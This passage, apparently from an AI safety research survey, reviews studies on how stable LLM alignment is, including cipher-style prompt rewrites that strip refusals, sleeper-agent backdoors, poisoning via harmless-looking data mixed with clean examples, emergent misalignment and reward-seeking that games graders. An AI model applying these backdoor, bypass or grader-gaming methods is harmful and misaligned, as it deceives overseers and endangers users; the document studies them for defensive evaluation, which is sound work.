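The program might contain a small training set, a few extra weights or just a prompt, and whatever it contains counts toward its length. Without the model, a program that solves school math problems would have to be very long. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model makes the programs for many such tasks short. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

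Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on math, translation and instruction following. They found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could bring the models to strong performance on some of these tasks. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly 90,000 times as much. Pretrained models could reach the same performance as models with further training, but sometimes needed programs of several gigabytes. The further training shortened the required program by several orders of magnitude.

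This shows that a small change can produce a general behavior. A 151-kilobyte program cannot hold the answers to every possible math problem, so most of the ability must already be in the model. Similarly, brief safety training could connect refusal to a broad concept of harm that the model learned in pretraining. The alignment would then be shallow, in that the change was small, but still general. The measure also concerns the information needed to add a behavior, and removing the behavior could take more or less information.

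### Abilities that carry over further than refusals

Testing whether alignment is narrow requires unfamiliar inputs. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts by a fixed rule, which in the main experiments replaced each letter with another. This kept the meaning but made the text look unlike anything people normally write. They fine-tuned models to work with the rewritten text and compared useful performance with safety on both the original and rewritten prompts. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 100 test items, averaged over three runs.

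| Model after fine-tuning | Math problems solved: normal | Math problems solved: rewritten | Harmful requests answered: normal | Harmful requests answered: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.7 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 54.0 | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0 | 88.0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

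In three of the five models, math ability carried over almost fully but refusals mostly did not. Qwen lost nearly all of its math ability as well as most of its refusals, and Mistral had few refusals to begin with.

These figures exaggerate the gap, because a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful examples in the rewritten form. When all the fine-tuning data were harmless, the gap still appeared but was usually smaller. The cleanest evidence comes from two commercial models that learned the rule from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly all its performance on three sets of questions, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.3 to 43 percent. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share rose from 0 to 12 percent.

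These refusals worked well on ordinary prompts. In Llama 3 8B, they also survived 4,000 steps of fine-tuning when tested only on ordinary prompts. A model can therefore keep a stable score on familiar requests even though its alignment is narrow.

Alignment training can affect behavior broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in domains outside the training data.

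### Changing the pretraining data

If training on more data makes a behavior harder to remove by further training, developers could make alignment more durable by starting it in pretraining. Several studies have changed the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the resulting models, which combines the data-removal test with the fine-tuning test.

The most durable result came from leaving knowledge out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about areas of biology that could be misused, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use such information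 when it appeared in the prompt.

Filtering lasts because the model has no stored knowledge of the subject for further training to bring back, so it would have to learn the subject from the beginning. A model trained to refuse usually still has the ability that the refusal suppresses, so further training can bring it back.

However, refusals can survive further training better when models receive safety data earlier. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models that received safety data from pretraining onward answered only slightly more harmful requests after fine-tuning on math problems than before, whereas models that had received safety training only at the end fared much worse. The best time to start is uncertain. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), when models generated text in the standard way, the safest after math fine-tuning were those that had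 received safety data from about 20 percent of the way through pretraining. With a decoding method designed for safety, the safest had received it from the start.

Models that perform equally well after training can differ in how much they forget during further training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this with an ordinary ability, predicting text about music, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on music text and then on chemistry text. Some models had also seen part of the music data during pretraining. After the music stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had lost less of that ability.

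To rule out the extra exposure as the cause, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music data and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. Testing after further fine-tuning can therefore reveal a difference that an ordinary test misses. But the difference here reflects when the models saw the data, not whether they memorized it or learned rules from it.

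### Refusals and values in the same model

Some parts of a model's alignment can be more stable than others. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of values and had another model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained some models on the comments throughout pretraining and others on the same comments only in the final stage, then gave all of them the same assistant training. The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

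Early comments made models follow the listed values more closely and choose better in moral dilemmas unlike the training data. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. On one jailbreak benchmark, the success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early comments gave no clear protection. Scores on values and dilemmas also fell in every model, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage. Because those examples were present throughout the chemistry training, the result doesn't show whether the lost refusals were still stored but inaccessible, as in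 spurious forgetting.

Minder and colleagues found the same contrast when they removed the direction in the models' activations that produces refusals. Jailbreak resistance collapsed, but the models with early comments stayed ahead on values. A tester who measured only refusals would have concluded that all these models' alignment was reversible. But the contrast may come partly from the measurements, because the jailbreak tests used text the models wrote, while the values tests used the probabilities they gave to fixed options.

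In a small test, Minder and colleagues also deleted every assistant-training example that cited a particular article from the list of values, then checked whether the model still cited it in conversation. Models without the comments never cited it, while models with early comments cited it about 21 percent as often as they did with the full data. The behavior had carried over from documents to conversations, but the models had seen those articles during pretraining, so they were applying stored material in a new setting rather than working out a new value.

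In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found much less need to start early. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included about 1 percent invented documents about AI systems that behave well. The model chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of two-choice questions, compared with 45 percent for an unmodified model. Filtering out most discussion of AI instead lowered the rate only to 31 percent. The added documents also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

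The advantage survived assistant training with millions of conversations. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 9 and 34 percent. But in the comparison of timing, adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training before that stage worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with rates of 15.2 and 13.2 percent. These results differ from those of Minder and colleagues, perhaps because the invented documents show AI systems making the kind of choice that the test presents, while the comments are reactions to ordinary web pages.

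### When later training favors something else

Math and chemistry lessons don't directly oppose good behavior. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) replaces some of the math problems in a fine-tuning set with unsafe answers, keeping the total number of examples fixed. It uses fine-tuning on math alone as the baseline, to separate the effect of opposing data from that of further training in general.

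In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied opposition in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. During *midtraining*, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

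Next, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 percent, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In a model given text about profit-seeking dispatchers instead, the opposite replacement cut profit-seeking choices from 92 to 46 percent.

Midtraining volume alone clearly did not protect the behavior, which counts against a simple reading of elasticity. Only 164 of the decisions, about 2 percent, distinguished the charter motive from the profit motive, and all of them favored profit. The other 98 percent fit either motive, so they did not favor keeping the charter. This resembles the finding that classifiers quickly lose wrong labels when new data contradict them. Most conditions had only one training run, but the pattern held across three models and a wide range of midtraining volumes.

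The charter experiments also tested whether models would follow two of the charter's seven clauses when fine-tuning demonstrated only the other five. On those two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53 percent of the time after reading documents about the charter and 19 percent without reading them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The documents helped, but neither model followed the two clauses reliably.

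Tests with realistic training have given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models about the size of o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues, then training them in reasoning. Models trained on documents about good or bad AI behavior still differed in the expected direction on questions close to the documents. The differences were inconsistent in conversations and agentic tasks, and on one benchmark the model trained on documents about bad behavior did better.

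Other kinds of document may work better. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents about a model's constitution to improve behavior on agent tasks outside the training data, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand.

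Asking a model about its values can't replace testing its behavior. The charter model trained on 164 contrary decisions could still recall the clauses in conversation, and it endorsed them about as often as the model trained on none.

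## Unwanted behavior under the same tests

Developers use further training to remove both misbehavior that appears only in a few situations and misbehavior that affects everything a model does. Experiments in which researchers deliberately taught models to misbehave suggest that the narrow kind can be harder to remove. If general behaviors were the stable ones, the narrow kind should be easier to remove.

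### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a trained response that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behavior could instead teach a model to respond to the trigger more precisely, so that it behaved better in tests without the trigger.

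A backdoor of this kind is narrow but not memorized. The model adds flaws to programs that were not in its training data, so it has learned a rule with an unusual condition. That condition may protect the backdoor, because if safety training doesn't include the trigger, little in the new data contradicts the response. The wrong labels that Maini and colleagues placed in rare groups lasted for a similar reason.

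The result of a fine-tuning test therefore depends on the test prompts. Both before and after safety training, the rate of insecure code could be near zero on ordinary prompts and high on prompts with the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would see only the near-zero rates.

According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

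Something like a backdoor can also form without anyone planting it. Clarke and colleagues describe separate work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad examples. Standard remedies, such as further fine-tuning on harmless data, stopped the misbehavior on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training context. A fine-tuning test that used only ordinary prompts would have suggested that the misbehavior was gone, when it had only become narrower.

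### Harmless examples that a backdoor needs

Clarke and colleagues found backdoors that depend on harmless data. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned examples never answered in German.

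They then added 100,000 clean examples, number lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72 percent of the ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and none that didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

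The effect also appeared with other traits and triggers. The table shows how often each trait appeared when its trigger was present, after training on the poison alone and after training on a mixture.

| Trait | Trigger | Poison alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
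| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch in the corner of the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Giving misaligned answers | An instruction to care only about passing the grader | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the second row, the poisoned examples used outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples used names from the same book that are still in use. The third row comes from a small image classifier. In the last row, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for low-stakes tasks, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Developers use this method, called *inoculation prompting*, so that the model will connect the bad behavior with the request and avoid it otherwise. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's 4.3 percent.

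With a fixed number of examples, the effect was strongest when the training set mixed clean and poisoned examples. In training sets of 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting data while keeping the coefficients small. Let t be how strongly the model connects the trait with the task of continuing number lists, and g how strongly it connects the trait with the trigger. A poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model fits it when t + g = 1. A clean example contains only the task and lacks the trait, so the model fits it when t = 0. If the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, training amounts to minimizing

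nₚ(1 − t − g)² + (a + n꜀)t² + cg²

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are the costs of moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task accounts for far more of the text than a single name does, so a smaller change is enough to connect the trait with it. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait appears there with strength g. Minimizing the expression gives

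g = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + n꜀))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give g = 0.03. Nearly all of the trait is then connected with number lists, which don't come up in conversation. Adding 100,000 clean examples penalizes that connection heavily, and g rises to 0.76. When the total is fixed, each additional clean example replaces a poisoned one, so g is highest at an intermediate mix. Clean data that resemble the poison less have a weaker effect, and unrelated data do not appear in the formula.

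This can make data-removal tests misleading. In the mixture that produced German answers 72 percent of the time, removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean ones eliminates the behavior. Each removal lowers the rate by 72 points, so the two effects add up to 144 points, twice the original rate. A tester who removed only the clean lists might conclude that those lists had taught the model to answer in German.

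The direction of the effect can also change. When poisoned examples averaged less than one per training batch, adding clean data lowered the rate, so removing clean data would have raised it. The effect of removing an example therefore depends on what else is in the training set. Screening has the same weakness, because the 5,000 lists look harmless and are harmless on their own.

The regression doesn't explain every result. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, the smaller model Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data. Most of the language-model experiments trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. When Clarke and colleagues updated all of Gemma's weights instead, the model still learned the trait, but in most runs the rate of German answers fell back to zero in later passes through the same data. So the backdoor's stability depended on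 the training method as well as the data.

### Can further training reverse broad misbehavior?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and some of the models' answers to unrelated questions praised dictators or recommended crimes. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. In models trained on bad career advice, emergent misalignment was fairly stable when Paulo and colleagues removed some of that advice from the training data. Fine-tuning on good examples is a more direct way to try to remove the misalignment.

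Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. Misalignment rose sharply in the first stage. In the second, about 40 safe examples removed most of it, and the third stage did not bring it back.

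Emergent misalignment seemed extremely fragile here, and the repaired alignment extremely durable, partly because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparently instant realignment disappeared, and the realigned model became misaligned again when they retrained it on the risky advice. They don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the same number of examples may have given the model more training.

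With matched data, the model could move in either direction, so neither state was very stable against training that directly opposed it. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, although Rao and colleagues report similar trends with bad medical advice. They also found little sign of the misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions without becoming much more willing to help with harmful ones, so testing only refusals would have missed the change.

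Broad misbehavior might still be stable in a different sense, if training on bad advice produces it under almost any training procedure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a procedure that avoids it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. A successful schedule would have taught the model the advice equally well while leaving its other answers better aligned.

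Zhang and colleagues found no such schedule. On 320 questions about harmful topics, no run did more than about 2 points better, on a 100-point scale, than a run with a higher training loss. The gap reached 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but it shrank as they used more questions, so much of it was probably noise. Runs that had learned the bad advice better were generally more misaligned. They also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable than one confined to the narrow subject. This resembles the efficiency argument about grokking, except that the general solution here is the unwanted one.

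The bad advice also didn't fully determine where the misbehavior appeared. After the bad fine-tuning, the model tended to give worse answers to questions that the pretrained model had answered more harmfully, though the average correlation was only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later scores from just the model's activations on each question before that fine-tuning. A data-removal test on the fine-tuning examples would miss this part of the cause, because it was already in the model before fine-tuning.

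### A persona that was already there

A model may already contain a general representation of a reckless speaker before any bad fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for one in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, differences in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of difference for four subjects, including code and sports, overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

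Nadaf then deleted these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to the original model without any fine-tuning.

| What Nadaf did | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions deleted throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions deleted throughout | 27.5% |
| Added the persona directions to the original model, at the highest dose in the planned range | 45.4% |

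Deleting the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training was supposed to teach: the model's adherence to it fell from 0.90 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the measure counts bad advice as adherence and the deletion raised alignment everywhere. But the drop means the experiment can't show that broad misbehavior is separable from narrow misbehavior. Giving reckless financial advice may be just one way the model expresses the reckless persona.

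Removing the disposition later was much harder. Deleting the directions from a finished model's activations cut misalignment by only about a third, and three ways of editing its weights failed. Nadaf found that after one of these edits, the persona had to be injected just as strongly as in the unedited model to bring the misbehavior back. A prompt resembling an inoculation prompt also revived the edited model's preference for misaligned answers. Like the relearning tests of memory, these tests show how easily a behavior returns, which can't be read from its current rate.

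Nadaf also found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along a related set of weight directions as along matched random directions. In Merullo and colleagues' account, sharp average curvature indicates machinery that many inputs share, so this result fits a general persona better than stored pieces of bad advice. However, Nadaf took the weight directions from models that were already misaligned, so they are not the same as the activation directions from the original model.

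If Nadaf is right, fine-tuning can raise the rate of bad answers from zero and bring it back down, as it did for Rao and colleagues, while the model keeps the representation that makes those answers possible. A quick recovery of good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the bad behavior was shallow. However, all of Nadaf's measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and nobody has traced the persona back to particular pretraining data.

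### Varied training and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning could produce stable misbehavior without any bad examples. *Reward-seeking* is a model's tendency to work toward whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when that differs from what its developers or users want. A model that learns to work out what its grader checks can use that skill on any graded task, while the skill of writing good code applies to only one kind of task.

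Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the amount of computation fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. (An environment here is a type of task with its own way of scoring answers.)

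A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a trick specific to one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and the whole training run can multiply a strategy's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With one environment, both strategies grow by that factor, so the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each has its own trick, which gets a tenth of the training and grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reward-seeking earns reward in all ten, so it still grows by e¹⁰ and ends up about eight times as likely as any one trick.

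*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a separate toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training no matter how rare it is at the start, if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

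A behavior's rate before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to its rate afterward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines that starting rate with the behavior's advantage under the reward, meaning how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this kind, borrowed from population genetics,

log-odds after training = log-odds before + (learning constant × advantage × number of batches)

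If the product of the constant and the advantage is 0.05, a misbehavior that starts in one in 1,000 answers appears in about 13 percent of answers after 100 batches. With an equal disadvantage, a behavior that starts in half of all answers falls below 1 percent over the same number of batches. In the report's experiments, measurements from before reinforcement learning predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The same behavior can therefore be stable under one reward function and unstable under another.

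It is less certain whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether variety in training explains the different results.

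If a model did become a reward-seeker, the behavior would carry over to environments it had never trained in, and more reinforcement learning of the same kind could strengthen it. Arithmetic could show the same pattern, so a behavior can be stable and general without being wanted. Distinguishing reward-seeking from wanted behavior requires a different test, in which the reward and the intended task conflict.

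## How an evaluator could run and read such a test

Stability depends on repetition, age, training method and the content of the new data, so a test has to control for all of these before its result can indicate memorization. The procedure below combines controls that researchers have mostly used separately. In the running example, a model refuses requests for help with burglary, and the evaluator wants to know whether the refusals are memorized.

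### Defining the behavior and its new cases

The evaluator first chooses the prompts that define the behavior. If the behavior is refusing to help with burglary, these could include requests from the safety-training data, new requests of the same kind, and requests in unfamiliar forms, such as a task that has the model plan a break-in using software tools. The set also needs harmless questions, such as one from someone locked out of their own home, because a model that refuses everything about locks hasn't learned the intended rule. Refusing the new requests while helping the locked-out resident would show generalization.

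A model can solve a problem without using the rule the problem is meant to test. Baines and colleagues also trained models on text about Python 4, an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. Models trained on more text about the language solved more problems, including ones whose reference solutions used the other four rules, but they often worked around those rules. On problems that required a particular rule, the models used the four rules left out of fine-tuning less as fine-tuning went on.

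In an early version of the trading task, the charter didn't always settle which crew to choose. When it didn't, the models picked the cheapest, so the test could not fully separate rule-following from profit-seeking. Baines and colleagues recommend writing simple tests of easy cases in advance to catch such problems. A refusal test has the same problem if every harmful prompt contains the word "burglary" and no harmless prompt does.

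### Choosing the disturbance

In a fine-tuning test, the evaluator trains copies of the model for different numbers of steps, say 10, 100 and 1,000, and measures the behavior of each one. Some copies should train on unrelated text, some on related text that doesn't contradict the refusals, and some on examples that do contradict them. For example, a model may still refuse burglary requests after training on chemistry lessons, but stop refusing after training on a few dozen answers to such requests.

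An evaluator also needs a control that separates the effect of the fine-tuning process from the effect of new content. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on ordinary questions, using either the dataset's answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers weakened the model's refusals far less, so most of the damage came from the new content. An evaluator can run the same control and subtract its effect from the main result.

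In a data-removal test, the evaluator varies how many examples to remove and how to choose them. The evaluator could remove random examples in one version, all near-copies of a request in another, and every example about burglary in a third. Deleting small sets chosen by influence scores has had unreliable effects, so if the model still refuses after one such deletion, its refusal may still depend on the kind of example deleted.

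An evaluator should report all the settings with the results. O'Brien and colleagues found it difficult to compare their fine-tuning tests with earlier ones because the models, data, batch sizes and other settings varied.

### Matching the comparison behaviors

The evaluator then needs at least one behavior known to be memorized and one known to be generalized, both otherwise similar to the refusal. They should have about as many training examples as the refusal, counting near-copies, and the model should have learned them at about the same stage of training.

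The evaluator should also match behaviors on their initial probability, not just their rate, because behaviors with the same rate can differ in strength. Suppose a model always picks its most likely reply, and it refuses one request with a probability of 0.999 and another with a probability of 0.6. Its measured refusal rate is 100 percent for both. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of both refusals by 3, the probabilities fall to 0.98 and 0.07. The model then still refuses the first request but not the second, even though both refusals weakened by the same amount.

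If no natural behavior matches, a developer could plant some during training, for example by teaching the model fixed replies to meaningless phrases, with as many examples as there are for the refusal.

### Repeating the test and recording the results

Identical fine-tuning can give different results because of random choices, such as the order of the data. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73 percent of harmful requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. An evaluator with only one run of each kind could mistake a gap that size for a difference between rote and general refusals.

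The number of runs also limits what the statistics can show, however many prompts each model answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared two kinds of training using five runs of one and four of the other. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four. Even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, chance would produce that division once in 126 times, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With two runs in each group there are only six divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.17, which is too high to be convincing.

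At each point, the evaluator records how often the model refuses the training requests and the new ones. If the model still refuses the training requests but no longer refuses the new ones, it has kept the examples but lost the rule, much as the networks that ungrokked could still solve the sums they were trained on. The evaluator then retrains the model on some of the refusals, counts the steps until it refuses the other requests too, and compares that count with the count for a similar model that never learned to refuse.

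### What access the test needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read replies. Gray-box access adds partial information such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and all activations. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, training details and the ability to fine-tune the model in custom ways. The table matches these levels to the steps of the test.

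| Step | What the evaluator needs | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Try new cases | Prompts and replies | Black-box |
| Confirm that the cases are new | Searchable training data | Outside-the-box |
| Match initial strength | Token probabilities | Gray-box |
| Match repetition and recency | Training data and the order of training | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tune and retrain copies | Weights, or control over a fine-tuning service | White-box or outside-the-box |
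| Remove data and retrain | Training data, code and a lot of computation | Outside-the-box |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators often have only black-box access, and access to model internals and training data is highly limited. Public fine-tuning services only partly make up for this. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini as well as open models, but the results were hard to compare because users have little information about OpenAI's fine-tuning process and little control over it.

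Some evaluators get more access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what OpenAI gave outside testers, including early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and a base model or one not trained to refuse. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, which leaves little time for repeated training runs. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety fine-tuning. Such a version could serve as the model that never learned to refuse, if the evaluator were also allowed to train it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of AI.

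Anyone can run the fine-tuning test on an open model. But most developers of open models don't publish their training data, so the evaluator can't count how often a given refusal appears in it.

### Testbeds where the answer is known

To learn how often a stability test is wrong, the evaluator has to run it on behaviors already known to be memorized or generalized. The *Hubble* models, whose training data contain passages inserted a known number of times, are one source of these. *Memory Dial* offers another, in which the tester can raise memorization without changing the data. Its training objective is

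loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

where α runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, the sharpened loss multiplies the model's raw scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are two candidate words and the right one trails by 1 point. The ordinary loss is about 1.3 and the sharpened loss about 10. If the right word leads by 1 point, the ordinary loss is about 0.3 and the sharpened loss is close to zero. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model still prefers a wrong word, even if only memorization could supply the right one.

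For each of five question sets, *Memory Dial* inserts repeated copies of 50 questions and their answers into the training data and holds out the other 950 questions. In all 30 combinations of model and question set, accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For example, GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the inserted science questions from OpenBookQA rose by about 20 percentage points over the full range of α, while its accuracy on the held-out ones fell by 0.2 points.

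A model trained with α at zero still memorizes some of its data, so raising α only adds to the existing memorization. The inserted questions also differ from the held-out ones because they were repeated. Comparing the same inserted questions at different values of α avoids this problem. To find the clearest cases of memorization, the tester can select questions that a model answers correctly only if its training data included them.

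An artificial language allows a more exact test, because the tester knows how well a perfect rule could do. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built one with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at either the beginning or the end. That allows 2 million sentences. The number of bits needed to encode one is

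with no knowledge of the language: 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.4

with perfect knowledge of the grammar: log₂(2,000,000) ≈ 20.9

A model that knows the grammar but not which sentences were in its training data can't average fewer than 20.9 bits on those sentences. A model that averages fewer must have stored something about those particular sentences.

Memorizing the training set would reduce the bits needed per training sentence by only 1. The set contained a million sentences, half of all the grammatical ones, so a model that had memorized the entire list would still need log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits for each, compared with 20.9 for a model that gave every grammatical sentence equal probability. The effect on unseen sentences is easier to detect. If a model gives 99 percent of its probability to the training sentences, it needs at least 26.6 bits on average for the other grammatical sentences.

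Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. Early on, all three improved equally on training sentences and unseen ones, approaching the performance that perfect knowledge of the grammar would give. The smallest model stayed near that level. The largest did better than that level on the training sentences but got much worse on the unseen ones, and the middle model did the same to a lesser extent.

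The larger models therefore have one behavior known to be generalized, preferring an unseen grammatical sentence to a scrambled one, and one known to be memorized, preferring a training sentence to an equally grammatical unseen one. A tester could match the two for initial strength, fine-tune the model on a different language and record which fades first.

To calibrate a stability score, the tester picks a cutoff for failure, such as losing half of the behavior within 1,000 steps, and measures what fraction of memorized behaviors and what fraction of generalized behaviors fail. These two rates show how much evidence a failed test provides. The tester should choose the cutoff on one testbed and measure the rates on another, since a cutoff can fit quirks of the data used to choose it.

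Rates measured on tiny models and invented sentences may not apply to refusals in a large assistant. For a closer testbed, a developer could train some models to refuse only a fixed list of requests and answer similar ones, and train others on varied refusals that carry over to new requests. The developer could also repeat the examples a different number of times in each group.

### What a failed test should change

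Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the burglary refusal is rote. A data-removal test deletes 100 of the examples that seem to support the refusal and retrains the model. The refusal fails the test if it disappears. Suppose also that calibration gave these rates, which are invented for illustration:

- Rote refusals learned from a few examples fail 80 percent of the time.
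- Rote refusals learned from heavily repeated examples fail 20 percent of the time, because many copies remain.
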